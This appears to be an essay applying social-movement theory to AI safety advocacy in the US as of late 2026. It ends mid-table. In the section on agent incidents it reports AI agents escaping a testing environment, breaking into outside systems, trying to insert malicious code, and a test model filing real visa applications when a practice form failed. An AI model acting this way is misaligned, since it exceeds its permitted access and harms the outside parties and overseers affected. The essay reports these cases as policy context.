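# Movement strategy when officials are unwilling to act: the political mediation prescription and AI safety advocacy

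## What the political mediation prescription says

Political mediation theory is political sociology's account of how social movements get governments to change policy. Its central idea is that no tactic works everywhere, because results depend on the officials a movement has to deal with. The sociologist Edwin Amenta and several co-authors developed the theory from the early 1990s onward, mostly by studying the US campaign for old-age pensions during the Great Depression. In practice, the theory implies that a movement with supporters in government can win with petitions and rallies, but one whose demands officials would rather ignore or reject has to put at risk something those officials value, which for elected politicians usually means their seats.

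The political mediation prescription advises movements on what to do when the officials who could grant their demands are unwilling to, a problem most movements eventually face. This question matters now to AI safety advocates, the people and groups, from lobbying organisations to protest groups, who seek limits on advanced AI because of its large-scale risks.

Older research assumed that whatever helps a movement recruit people will also help it win, according to *The Political Consequences of Social Movements*, a review of the field by Amenta, Caren and colleagues (2010). Several cases fit that assumption poorly. For example, the Ku Klux Klan's language of "us" and "them" drew members but then hurt the Klan in elections. Scholars also disagree about whether movements matter much compared with parties, institutions and public opinion. Political mediation theorists stopped looking for a tactic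 that always works and asked which tactics work in which settings.

Amenta and his co-authors developed the theory largely from one case, the Townsend movement. In 1933 Francis Townsend, a physician in Long Beach, California, published a plan in a local newspaper for the government to pay $200 a month to every citizen aged 60 or over. According to the Social Welfare History Project, a 2 per cent national sales tax would fund the pensions, and recipients had to be retired, have no record of habitual crime and spend the money inside the country within 30 days. Within about two years, some 7,000 Townsend Clubs had more than 2.2 million members. Townsend at first expected President Franklin Roosevelt to endorse the plan. According to the Social Security Administration's *The Townsend Plan Movement*, Roosevelt thought it irresponsible and unworkable, and economists estimated that it would take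 half the nation's income. The Social Security Act of 1935 disappointed Townsend's followers because it provided no immediate payments and would give a worker who had averaged $100 a month for 40 years a pension of only $35 a month. They kept campaigning through the 1940s. Congress raised Social Security benefits sharply in 1950, which removed much of the plan's appeal, though an organisation survived in some form until at least the early 1980s.

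### From mobilisation to policy

In this theory, a movement is a "challenger", meaning a politically disadvantaged group that organises people for sustained action to win something from the state. Amenta and colleagues count lobbying, lawsuits and press conferences as movement activity, along with marches and civil disobedience. They exclude associations of businesses and professionals, such as the US Chamber of Commerce, from the definition because their members already have political standing. Since the definition includes mobilising ordinary citizens, a few policy experts who brief legislators without mobilising anyone are a borderline challenger at best.

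A challenger seeks a collective benefit, a gain that reaches a whole group whether or not its members took part in the movement. A pension law, for example, also pays old people who never joined a Townsend Club. Amenta and colleagues prefer this standard to "success" because a movement can fail to win its stated programme and still win a great deal for the people it represents. The $200 pension never became law, but the movement may still have left old people better off. Conversely, a group may receive benefits that its movement did nothing to cause.

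The process starts with mobilisation, which in a democracy requires fairly large numbers of committed people and claims that outsiders find plausible. These two requirements can conflict. The promise of a $200 monthly pension drew many people into the Townsend Clubs, but opponents then used the figure to turn the public against the movement's own bills, which asked for much smaller pensions.

Mobilisation by itself does not change policy. Amenta and colleagues contrast it with buying a pizza as a group, where the only hard part is getting enough people to chip in. A movement that has gathered members, money and signatures still depends on officials, because only they can enact a law.

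Executives, legislators, administrators and judges have their own goals, including re-election, party principles, personal convictions and an agency's mission. They are more likely to act when they expect the movement to help or obstruct those goals, for instance by bringing new voters into a coalition or building public support for an agency's work. "Mediation" means that the movement affects policy through officials' calculations about these goals. Even a tactic with high turnout won't affect policy unless it changes those calculations. A sanction is a penalty or reward that a movement can attach to an official's decision. The usual example is the loss or gain of votes, though how much weight an official gives it varies a good deal.

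Policy changes in stages. An issue reaches the agenda, somebody writes a bill, legislators vote on it, and an agency carries it out. A movement that matters at one stage can be irrelevant at the next, and protest seems to have the most effect at the agenda stage. *Age for Leisure?* (Amenta, Caren and Olasky 2005), a study of the pension movement, builds this into the theory by making the value of a strategy depend on the kind of influence a movement seeks as well as on the political context. The people a movement needs to persuade also change from stage to stage. A senator who casts the deciding vote on a bill may have had no part in drafting it and will have little say over how an agency enforces it.

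### Which context calls for which action

Political context means the stance and powers of the elected officials, agencies and institutions that a movement must influence to win. It is specific to a venue, meaning a body with power to decide the matter, such as a legislature, a court or a state government. The same demand can therefore face a hostile context in Washington and a friendly one in a state capital.

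The prescription depends mainly on two features of the political context. The first is the regime, which here means the party or coalition that holds elected power at a given time, rather than a constitutional system or a dictatorship. The second is the domestic bureaucracy, the government agencies with authority over the issue, whose staff may help or hinder a movement. The level of democracy is a more basic condition. Amenta and colleagues consider influence over policy extremely difficult to achieve by any means where the state greatly restricts a group's political rights, so the prescription is mainly for groups that can vote and organise.

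The core claim of *The Strategies and Contexts of Social Protest* (Amenta, Halfmann and Young, 1999) is that mobilisation and limited protest will yield collective benefits in specified favourable circumstances, but that a movement needs more assertive action in specified less favourable ones. Limited protest, such as petitions, letters and peaceful rallies, shows support without threatening officials, while assertive action carries stronger sanctions against them. The two features of the context combine to give four situations.

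| | Bureaucracy supportive and professional | Bureaucracy hostile, or no agency with authority |
|---|---|---|
| **Regime supportive** | Limited protest, enough to show officials that people want the policy | More assertive action aimed at the agency, or at getting one created |
| **Regime hostile or indifferent** | More assertive action aimed at elected officials, chiefly through elections | Assertive action against elected officials and the agency alike |

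The top left is the easy case because officials there already lean towards the movement and mostly need evidence that acting will be popular, or at least safe. A threat adds little and may annoy officials who were going to help anyway.

When some officials support a policy and others oppose it, the prescription is to target those standing in the way and leave allies alone. Suppose a legislative majority opposes compulsory audits of AI developers, while the staff of the relevant agency favour them. A movement following the prescription would try to unseat the legislators rather than picket the agency. Friendly staff can still be of some help while the legislature is opposed, because agencies can sometimes extend a policy without new legislation, as state labour commissions have done in the United States.

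In the reverse case, the regime is friendly but the agency is hostile or does not exist, so a movement can win a vote and still see the law go unenforced. Civil servants are not elected, so voters can influence them only through the politicians who fund agencies and appoint their heads. Movements can also sue over the enforcement of existing laws, and American movements place their own people in agencies and on commissions far more often than they get them elected. Where no agency exists, creating one may be the most valuable thing a movement can win. Amenta and colleagues cite the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal laws against job discrimination and gave the civil rights movement added resources and legitimacy.

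Indifferent officials belong in the same category as hostile ones. A legislator who doesn't object to a bill but has no reason to spend time on it will not pass it, and another polite letter will not give them a reason.

### Assertive and disruptive action

Earlier scholars classified tactics by their form. They called strikes, occupations and blockades "disruptive", and lobbying, lawsuits and election work "assimilative", because they thought a group that used the ordinary channels had to some extent accepted the system's terms. The labels also implied that disruption was more powerful than institutional politics.

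Amenta and colleagues drop the distinction and rank tactics by assertiveness, meaning the strength of the sanctions they carry, because politicians fear losing office. A sit-in at a senator's office gives the staff an unpleasant afternoon. It may win the movement some news coverage, but it may also win the senator some sympathy. A legal, conventional campaign that can shift 5,000 votes in a district where the last election turned on 3,000 threatens the incumbent's job. The campaign therefore ranks well above the sit-in in assertiveness, even though the sit-in is more radical in form.

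The two scales measure different things, so a tactic can score high on both. Disruptive action interferes with normal activity, and it may or may not sanction the official concerned. A strike that closes a port shortly before an election can do a governor serious political damage, while a blockade outside a company's office may do none. Similarly, an electoral threat is assertive only if voters back it. An organisation that endorses candidates but cannot move votes is using a conventional tactic without imposing any sanction, so it is in about the same position as the petitioners.

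Goldstone (2004) argues that protest is usually one of several methods used by groups already active in politics, whereas the older picture also assumed that movements consist of outsiders who protest because the ordinary channels are closed to them. On Goldstone's account, protest can be expected to spread as representative government spreads. If this is right, a movement is usually deciding where to put the next month's volunteers and money, rather than committing itself to either protest or politics. The assertiveness scale suits that decision better than the old pair of labels did.

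### Disruption as the source of power: Piven and Cloward

Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward made the best-known case for putting disruption first, in *Poor People's Movements* (1977). Poor people have little money and few connections, and politicians can usually discount their votes. But they can stop cooperating by striking, withholding rent or rioting. When they do so at a time of electoral instability, leaders worried about their coalitions spend public money to restore calm.

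Amenta and colleagues class this, too, as a political mediation argument, because disruption gets results only when elected leaders have reason to feel insecure. The two accounts therefore overlap, but they differ on speed and organisation. Piven and Cloward describe unrest followed fairly quickly by concessions (or by repression, a danger they recognised). Most of the processes that interest Amenta are slow, such as building a bloc of endorsed legislators over several elections. Piven and Cloward also distrusted formal membership organisations, which they thought absorb the energy that disruption needs. Amenta's prescription can hardly do without such organisations, because a credible threat to unseat legislators takes members in many districts and leaders who can direct them. An earlier study by the sociologist William Gamson supports Amenta on this point. It compared a sample of American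 challengers and found that the more bureaucratic ones were more likely to win new advantages.

In practice, the disagreement between Amenta and Piven and Cloward depends on whether a group can threaten politicians with its votes. Piven and Cloward offer disruption as a strategy for people who cannot vote or whose votes no party needs, while Amenta mainly warns that such people will find influence very hard to get. If a group's members can vote and care enough about one issue to vote on it, disruption seems a less direct way to threaten politicians than voting.

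### Needing assertive action and winning with it

The theory holds that in a bad context a movement is unlikely to win without assertive action. This leaves open how often a movement wins with it, so officials who ignore petitions may not give way under pressure either. Under the 1999 wording, limited protest will yield benefits in favourable circumstances, while in unfavourable ones a movement needs something stronger, with no assurance that it will work. By 2010 Amenta and colleagues had softened even the claim about favourable circumstances, writing that limited protest is "likely to be sufficient".

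They also describe policy gains as harder to achieve where either the regime or the bureaucracy offers no support. Scholars have found policy especially hard to change when large political or material resources are at stake, when the issue is military, when it follows a country's main political divide, or when public opinion on it is already very strong.

Suppose that when officials are friendly, a movement wins 60% of the time by holding rallies and writing letters. When officials are hostile, the same tactics win 2% of the time and a serious electoral campaign wins 10%. The prescription would then be good advice because the campaign makes winning five times as likely, though the movement would still lose 90% of the time.

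Numbers like these also make the historical record hard to interpret. Movements that follow the prescription will use electoral threats mainly against hostile officials and rallies mainly with friendly ones. A simple count of outcomes would then show threats failing 90 per cent of the time and rallies succeeding 60 per cent of the time, and an observer could conclude that threats backfire. The same problem arises in medicine when doctors give a drug only to the sickest patients. A fair comparison would vary the tactic while holding the context fixed, which is much harder with governments than with patients.

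Large goals bring a further complication. In the United States a movement can rarely take control of the government through a party of its own. A national challenger there with far-reaching aims, Amenta and colleagues argue, is likely to need all of the following at once:

- a favourable partisan context
- its issue already on the agenda
- strong organisation and mobilisation
- credible claims directed at elites and the general public
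- plausible assertive action, such as electoral work that punishes opponents and helps friends

This list is slightly at odds with the table, which presents assertive action as what a movement turns to when the regime is unfriendly, whereas the list requires it in addition to a friendly regime. The most likely explanation is that the two apply to gains of different sizes. Assertive action may win something modest from unwilling officials, such as a larger payment under an existing programme. For a major new policy, it probably cannot substitute for a friendly majority, so its main use under a hostile regime is to help replace the majority in power.

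A movement that mistakes "required" for "sufficient" will expect a concession from the officials now in office and may give up when none comes after one election. Avoiding this mistake makes the initial decision harder, because the movement must then judge whether a one-in-ten chance justifies an electoral campaign. That depends on how many people and how much money the campaign needs and on what else they could do, and the model includes neither factor.

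## How to judge whether the political context is unfavourable

The prescription's usefulness depends on judging the political context correctly. Amenta and colleagues list the conditions that matter, but their review contains no step-by-step test. A reader can build one by asking four questions, in order, about a single demand in a single venue.

1. Does the group have full democratic rights? Amenta and Young (1999), in *Democratic States and Social Movements*, call a state democratic if suffrage is relatively inclusive, citizens have the right to associate, and the state answers largely to elected officials.
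2. Do the elected officials who could grant or block the demand support it? The answer should be a list of names and offices with evidence beside each. Votes, signatures and vetoes count for more than speeches.
3. Does an agency have authority over the matter, and do its staff sympathise? Authority means the power to compel, plus a budget and people to use it. An agency that can only publish advice falls well short.
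4. Is the issue already on the agenda? Scheduled hearings, official deadlines and bills with sponsors in the majority are better signs than news coverage.

Checking whether the issue is on the agenda mainly helps a movement judge how much is left for protest to do, which is less once officials are already working on the issue.

Elected officials in the United States can be hard to judge as a single "regime", because one party may hold the presidency while the other holds Congress. Amenta and Young point out that the separation of powers creates veto points, since the executive and the legislature can block each other and the courts can block both. They argue that this especially hurts challengers, who usually need new laws, while everyday politics already suits established groups, who mostly need to stop things. How favourable the context is for a new law therefore depends roughly on the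 least willing official with a veto, unless the others have the votes to override. A movement that wants to stop a law needs only one friendly veto holder. Advocates could therefore face a bad context in Washington for passing a licensing law and, at the same time, a good one for defeating a bill that weakens state AI laws.

### Hostility, indifference and division

Officials may fail to act because they oppose a demand, don't care about it, or can't agree on what to do.

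A hostile official has a reason to refuse a measure and works to stop it, for example by promising a veto. A movement has to outweigh that reason or replace the official. An indifferent official has no such reason and may need only a little pressure, such as constituents raising the issue at every public meeting or an accident that makes inaction embarrassing.

A divided legislature looks much the same from outside as an unwilling one, because neither passes anything. But a divided legislature produces several competing bills, and its members argue about licensing or liability rather than about whether to act. Threats do little here, since they don't resolve disagreements about the text. A compromise draft helps more, and so does pressure on the few members who are holding out.

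Advocates can tell these cases apart by watching how a legislator responds to the mildest version of their demand. Suppose they want compulsory audits of AI developers and she refuses. If she also opposes a bill that only makes companies report accidents, she is probably hostile. If she ignores that bill, she is probably indifferent. If she sponsors a reporting bill of her own, she is an ally who prefers a different bill.

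### Policies that are hard for any movement to shift

Some policies are hard for movements to influence even when officials are fairly friendly. The 2010 review identifies four such types: policies with high stakes, military policies, policies tied to the main party divide, and policies on which public opinion is very strong. On these, a movement is more likely to face powerful opponents inside and outside the state. One study in the review found that antiwar movements had no influence on military spending. Another attributed the small effect of protest against the Vietnam War to the movement's inability to threaten elites and persuade the public at the same time.

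High material stakes are the condition that most clearly applies to AI. In November 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, resigned over an affair with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value within days, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, and President Donald Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the board until it reinstated him. The episode did not involve safety rules, but an industry the president follows this closely will have defenders when someone proposes to limit it.

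AI policy is partly military policy, which matters more for some demands than for others. Trump has repeatedly argued that regulation could slow the United States in its race with China, as McQue (2026) reported in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*. That argument applies directly to a proposal to cap the capabilities of new models, but a rule that makes companies report break-ins by their AI systems can be presented as a security measure.

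AI safety has not so far followed the main party divide. In September 2026 the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar was negotiating a safety bill with two Republicans, Ted Cruz and John Thune, according to LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House has co-chairs from both parties and more than two dozen members. But Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the most advanced AI models, and may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. If Democrats sponsor the main bills alone in 2027, Republican voters could start to see AI rules as a Democratic cause, and the issue would then belong to the hard type.

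It is difficult to say whether public opinion is "very strong". Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the question asked about both together, so the 56% may include voters who are angry about a nearby data centre and have no view on audits of AI models.

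On this evidence, advocates should expect to lose on most of their far-reaching demands, even under friendly officials. They can improve their odds somewhat by choosing demands that cost companies less and affect the rivalry with China less directly.

### The president and the White House in December 2026

Americans who want limits on AI clearly have democratic rights, since they can vote, organise, lobby and sue. Supporters in other countries cannot vote in US elections, however much US decisions affect them.

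Trump has mostly opposed restraints on AI. He rolled back his predecessor's AI policies and tried to stop states from making their own. On 14 September, after warnings from technology leaders, he dismissed the case for guardrails and said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*. Before the midterm elections, he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if the Republicans lost their majority, as Giella (2026) recounts in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*. They lost it, and he still talks about vetoes, though Reed (2026), in *Trump dubs himself ‘Veto Corleone’ as Democrats prepare to take power*, also reports signs that he is willing to work with Democrats in the new Congress.

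On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the agreement as voluntary. The companies promise to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of the whole process. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, but nobody can enforce it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also establishes no common auditor or single testing method.

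The accord's signatories accept that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. A president who rejected every binding rule on principle would be unlikely to sign that. But his signature is weak evidence of support, because he gave up nothing by signing and it commits him to nothing.

A few days later Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report, so its report is due in about February 2027. Its subjects include standards for advanced models and the possible harm from excessive regulation. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the charter proposes examining whether AI companies should have a legal duty to notify the government of security breaches and attempts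 to get round safeguards. Trump said the Force would reach out to public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). This gives advocates a formal channel to the government, and they can test whether it is open to them by asking for a meeting.

### The agencies

The federal standards body for AI is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. On 16 October, CAISSI and two security agencies published ten practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing. The practices are voluntary (National Law Review, *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*), so CAISSI cannot use them to compel developers to act.

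The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer protection, is investigating AI developers, and its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force. Unlike a list of good practices, an FTC inquiry is a real sanction. But the FTC's general power over unfair or deceptive business conduct applies more easily to a false claim about safety than to a dangerous model.

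The Justice Department has its own task force, which focuses on criminals and foreign states that misuse AI. Its founding memorandum of 13 October also assigns it to advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

The United States has agencies with an interest in AI, but apparently none with a general power to hold back an unsafe model. Lau and colleagues mention that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, is still asking Congress to give the government the power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. In the theory's terms, the bureaucracy on this issue is closer to "no agency with authority" than to "supportive and professional". The sympathies of its staff are hard to judge from outside, and they matter less while the staff have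 no authority to give orders.

### Congress after the midterms

The Republican-led Congress that sits until January declined to pass legislation restricting AI, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). In the 3 November elections, Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats.

These are large majorities, but too small for the Democrats to pass laws alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so a united Democratic party would need four Republican votes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require eleven Republican senators and, with every member voting, as many as 31 Republicans in the House.

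The Democrats are not united either. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that they agree on the need for guardrails but differ on licensing, liability and taxes. Their proposals range from technical standards to a bank-style federal charter for AI companies. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable standards and independent audits before release. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, wants to ban superintelligent AI. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees. These are ordinary disagreements, and a campaign to frighten Democratic legislators would not resolve them.

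Unlike legislation, investigations need neither 60 votes nor the president's signature. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. After January the same leaders will be able to issue subpoenas. In the Senate, Huang was due to appear before the Banking Committee on 3 December, and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, has promised to investigate both Nvidia's leadership and the administration. Much of this concerns chip sales to China rather than the safety of AI models, though Democrats have also put companies' disclosure of safety incidents on their oversight list.

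### How the agent incidents changed the setting

Much of this official activity followed a series of accidents with AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped their testing environment and broke into a system at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* describes other agents that infiltrated outside companies or tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. In October Anthropic disclosed another case, which Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete applications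 in May and August.

These events gave officials a concrete problem to respond to. By early September, members of both parties were making tentative proposals amid fears that developers could lose control of their models. Movements normally have to work hard for that kind of attention, but the accidents supplied much of it, so advocates now have more to gain from working on what the bills contain than from another demonstration of public concern.

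The accidents also made indifference riskier for the administration. Soon after Anthropic's disclosure, the Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately. On 17 October Clayton said that Americans want to know the government is "the cop on the beat", and he cited the visa applications as an example of why the Force was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. His statement is better evidence that the accidents caused this response than the order of events alone. The Force was still working on the issue on 12 November, when it discussed progress on national standards for reporting, according to UA.News' *Trump group discusses reporting AI-powered cyberattacks*.

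However, the shift is narrow, because the administration has changed its position on reporting accidents but shows little sign of doing so on limiting what companies may build. Trump made his "SMART PRESIDENT" remark about two months after the break-in at Hugging Face. Vance has since told Fox News, as Giella notes, that the administration does not expect a crisis, though he added that officials should be ready for one.

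It is also unclear how much the accidents contributed to the Senate negotiations, because they overlapped with an election campaign and with public warnings from people inside the companies. LaCasse's account, which draws on reporting by Semafor, attributes the negotiations largely to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone. A shock can also bring in recruits without adding to a movement's influence. If a protest group's membership doubles after an accident, that is some evidence of public concern but very little evidence that senators are more willing to act.

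### Are few officials willing to act?

In mid-September it was fair to call the political context unfavourable. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation. Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the midterms was "essentially shut", though a few senators were still trying. Even then, the problem was partly division among lawmakers. Nix (2026), in *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington*, described them as under mounting pressure but unable to agree on what to do.

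By December the description is too broad to be useful, because the answer changes with the demand.

| Demand | White House | Congress from January 2027 | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearings and investigations of AI companies | Cannot veto them | Incoming Democratic chairs have promised them | Favourable |
| Compulsory reporting of AI incidents | Has told developers to disclose and is studying a legal duty | Interest in both parties, disagreement over the text | Fairly favourable, with division |
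| Compulsory independent audits | Signed a voluntary version, has opposed binding safety mandates | Senior Democrats in favour, at least four Republican senators needed | Unfavourable unless Trump shifts |
| A ban or pause on more advanced AI | Opposed to slowing down, citing China | Sanders plans a bill, with some interest in both parties | Unfavourable |

Reasonable observers could disagree about the middle rows, mostly over how to classify Trump. Someone who goes by his veto threats would call him hostile. Sanders doubts Trump's fitness as a leader but thinks he may be persuadable on AI safety because "he changes his mind every day". A commentator in Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind* says Washington was "disengaged" from AI oversight until very recently, which is closer to indifference. Trahan doubts that the Force amounts to a lasting strategy without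 authority from Congress, and her fellow Democrat Josh Gottheimer has asked whether it is a public relations exercise. If their doubts are justified, the second row is too generous.

In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomes the veto as a barrier to heavy regulation and expects it to leave room for narrow bills. Cato also wants protection against officials who would arbitrarily use a power to shut down models. Its view matches the table quite well, although it welcomes the rows that would disappoint AI safety advocates. Its position also suggests that some opponents of a broad law might accept one with a precise trigger and review by a judge.

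Signing the accord and threatening vetoes both commit Trump to little, so neither is strong evidence of whether he is hostile. Better evidence should arrive in 2027. If the Force recommends a legal duty to report incidents and Trump signs a bill that creates one, it will have been wrong to call him hostile to that demand. If he vetoes a narrow reporting bill with Republican sponsors, advocates can conclude that he is hostile.

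### Inferring hostility from a failed bill

Most bills in Congress fail, whatever officials think of their subject. They run out of time, sit in a committee with other priorities, or lose to a rival draft from the same side. The main error in judging the political context is to conclude that officials are hostile because one's own bill failed.

A single failed bill is weak evidence that Congress is hostile. Suppose, for illustration, that a movement's bills fail 99% of the time in a hostile Congress and 90% of the time in a friendly one. An advocate who initially thought the two equally likely should, after one failure, raise the probability of hostility from 50% to about 52%. Five independent failures in a row would raise it only to about 62%.

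Obernolte is an example of this danger. He co-wrote the FRONTIER Act with Trahan but has not signed on to her changes, which would expand incident reporting, add audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models, and override only those state laws that are weaker than the federal rule. He may object only to the clause on state laws. If so, advocates who list him as an opponent and campaign against him if the new version stalls would lose one of the few Republicans who have put their names to a bill on frontier AI, in a Congress where the Democrats need Republican votes to pass almost anything. Before treating him as hostile, advocates should find out whether he would still vote for the version he co-wrote.

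## What makes a threat move an official

Once a movement knows which officials stand in its way, it has to work out what would change their minds. An official who refuses an unwelcome demand risks retaliation from the movement, but if she concedes, she may anger donors, party leaders or voters on the other side. She will usually choose whichever option harms her less.

The political scientist Joseph Luders built a theory of movement success on this comparison, working from the US civil rights movement. In *Conclusion* (2010), the last chapter of his book *The Civil Rights Movement and the Logic of Social Change*, he argues that the relative size of two costs generally predicts how a target will respond. Disruption costs are the losses a movement causes its target, directly or indirectly. Concession costs are the losses the target expects from granting the demand.

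"Disruption" here covers more than blockades and strikes. Luders (2012), in *Federal Responses to Civil Rights Mobilization*, argues that studies of the federal civil rights laws concentrate on protest and dramatic violence and neglect conventional political leverage. In his terms, an official who loses 5,000 votes because of a movement has incurred a disruption cost, even without a blockade or strike.

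The official yields when the expected cost of refusing exceeds the cost of conceding:

p × S > C

- S is the loss she would suffer if the movement carried out its sanction.
- p is the probability, in her own estimate, that she will suffer that loss if she refuses.
- C is the loss she expects from conceding.

Suppose a senator thinks that a campaign against her would cut her chance of re-election by 10 percentage points, and that the movement is 60% likely to run one if she refuses. Refusing then lowers her chance by 6 points on average. If conceding would lose her a donor whose support adds 4 points, she should concede.

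A movement can therefore win by raising p or S, or by lowering C. Public opinion is a poor guide to C. Most white southerners preferred segregation, as Luders notes in *The Calculus of Compromise* (2010), but relatively few gained much from it, so organised resistance was often weak. AI rules may present the opposite problem, since compulsory audits would cost most voters nothing, but the few companies that would pay for them have a great deal of money to spend on legislators.

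### When both costs are high

Luders's scheme also covers officials who find both options expensive, or neither.

| | Conceding costs little | Conceding costs a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Refusing costs little** | Conformer: follows local custom | Resister: opposes the movement consistently |
| **Refusing costs a lot** | Accommodator: concedes | Vacillator: alternates between token concessions, negotiation and repression |

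Turner and De Fazio's *Vacillators or Resisters?* applies the scheme to Northern Ireland in 1968, using cabinet minutes and police letters. Northern Ireland then had its own government at Stormont, run by unionists, who wanted to remain in the United Kingdom. A civil rights movement wanted fair access to public housing for the Catholic minority and a vote for every adult in local elections, where the right to vote depended on paying local property taxes. On 5 October, police attacked marchers in Derry with batons while an Irish television crew filmed.

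The coverage embarrassed the British government. Prime Minister Harold Wilson threatened to end London's financial support for Northern Ireland, and to impose universal suffrage himself if Stormont would not accept it. The Stormont ministers now had much to lose by refusing, but they also expected concessions to provoke violence from hard-line loyalists and a backlash from their own voters. On 22 November they announced five reforms, which covered housing and abolished the extra vote for companies but left out universal suffrage. The minister of home affairs, William Craig, had meanwhile banned new marches in Derry. Luders's scheme predicts this mixture of limited reform and repression for vacillators.

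Craig himself does not fit. He was under the same pressure as his colleagues, but he opposed the movement throughout, lost his post over it and went on opposing it for the rest of his life. Turner and De Fazio conclude that emotional and ideological costs belong in the calculation as well. (They allow that Craig may have been courting hard-line supporters, in which case he was calculating too.)

Conviction seems to belong in the inequality as an addition to C. But an analyst who adds it only after an official refuses can explain any refusal. To predict anything, the analyst has to estimate C beforehand, for example from the official's past votes.

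The scheme suggests that a stronger AI safety movement would get different results on different demands. Officials who now ignore a bill on incident reporting might accept it, because they would lose little by doing so. Officials who now oppose a pause on advanced AI would more likely offer a substitute, such as a voluntary agreement. The White House accord of September 2026 may be one.

### What makes a sanction credible

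A sanction can move an official if the movement can carry it out, the official believes the movement will do so, the sanction stops if she yields, and she has the power to deliver what the movement wants. A threat can fail if any one of these conditions is not met.

The most obvious reason a threat fails is that the organisation lacks the means to carry it out. An organisation with 50,000 people on its mailing list may have only 200 who will knock on doors, and they may all live in the same city. It can bluff for a while, but if it campaigns against a legislator and she wins easily, her colleagues will take its next threat less seriously.

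A movement with real means can still fail because officials underestimate it. *Local Protest and Federal Policy* (Andrews and Gaby 2015) examines how widespread and disruptive President John F. Kennedy's administration thought the civil rights conflict was, how long it expected the conflict to last, and whether it saw the grievances as legitimate. From 1960 to 1962 the administration mostly reacted to individual crises. Then, by one estimate, activists held 758 demonstrations in ten weeks of spring 1963. The Justice Department began collecting systematic data on civil rights activity across the South, and officials came to see the protest as pervasive and lasting. On 11 June Kennedy asked Congress to outlaw segregation in hotels, restaurants and shops.

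Persistence matters because an official who expects the pressure to fade can wait it out. A press release persuades her less than evidence she can check herself, such as money already in a campaign account, named volunteers in her district, or a legislator the movement has helped defeat.

The requirement that the sanction stop is easier to overlook. If the official expects the same punishment whatever she does, she has no reason to concede. Let q be the probability that she suffers the sanction even after yielding. The condition becomes:

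(p − q) × S > C

In the senator's case, p was 60%, S was 10 points and C was 4. If she thinks there is a 25% chance that the movement will campaign against her even if she concedes, conceding saves her only 3.5 points, which is less than C, so she should refuse. The movement has lost its influence over her even though it is as strong as before.

Movements made up of many groups are prone to this problem because no group can call off the others. After Stormont announced its reforms, the main civil rights association declared a truce, but the student group People's Democracy planned another march. Andrews and Gaby report that in the American South, too, local concessions ended protests in some cases but not in others. A group demanding an AI pause may likewise still campaign against a legislator who votes for AI audits. However, a single organisation can promise her in writing that it will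 withhold its own money and endorsement from her opponent.

Stopping too readily is also a mistake. Stormont's ministers obtained the truce without granting universal suffrage. If an organisation stops in return for any gesture, officials learn that gestures are enough, so it should decide in advance on the smallest concession it will accept.

Finally, threatening an official wastes effort if she cannot do what the movement demands. A state governor cannot sign a federal law, and a single representative cannot pass one. A representative can vote for a bill, sponsor it, or press for a hearing if she sits on the right committee, so a movement that threatens her should demand one of those things. Wilson's threats had force partly because the ministers he addressed could change the franchise, and partly because his own government had the legal authority to intervene if they refused.

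### From petitions to campaigns to unseat

The first five rows below list the usual actions against elected officials from weakest to strongest. Disruption and pressure on agencies have separate rows because their strength depends on whom they reach.

| Action | What it threatens | Main weakness |
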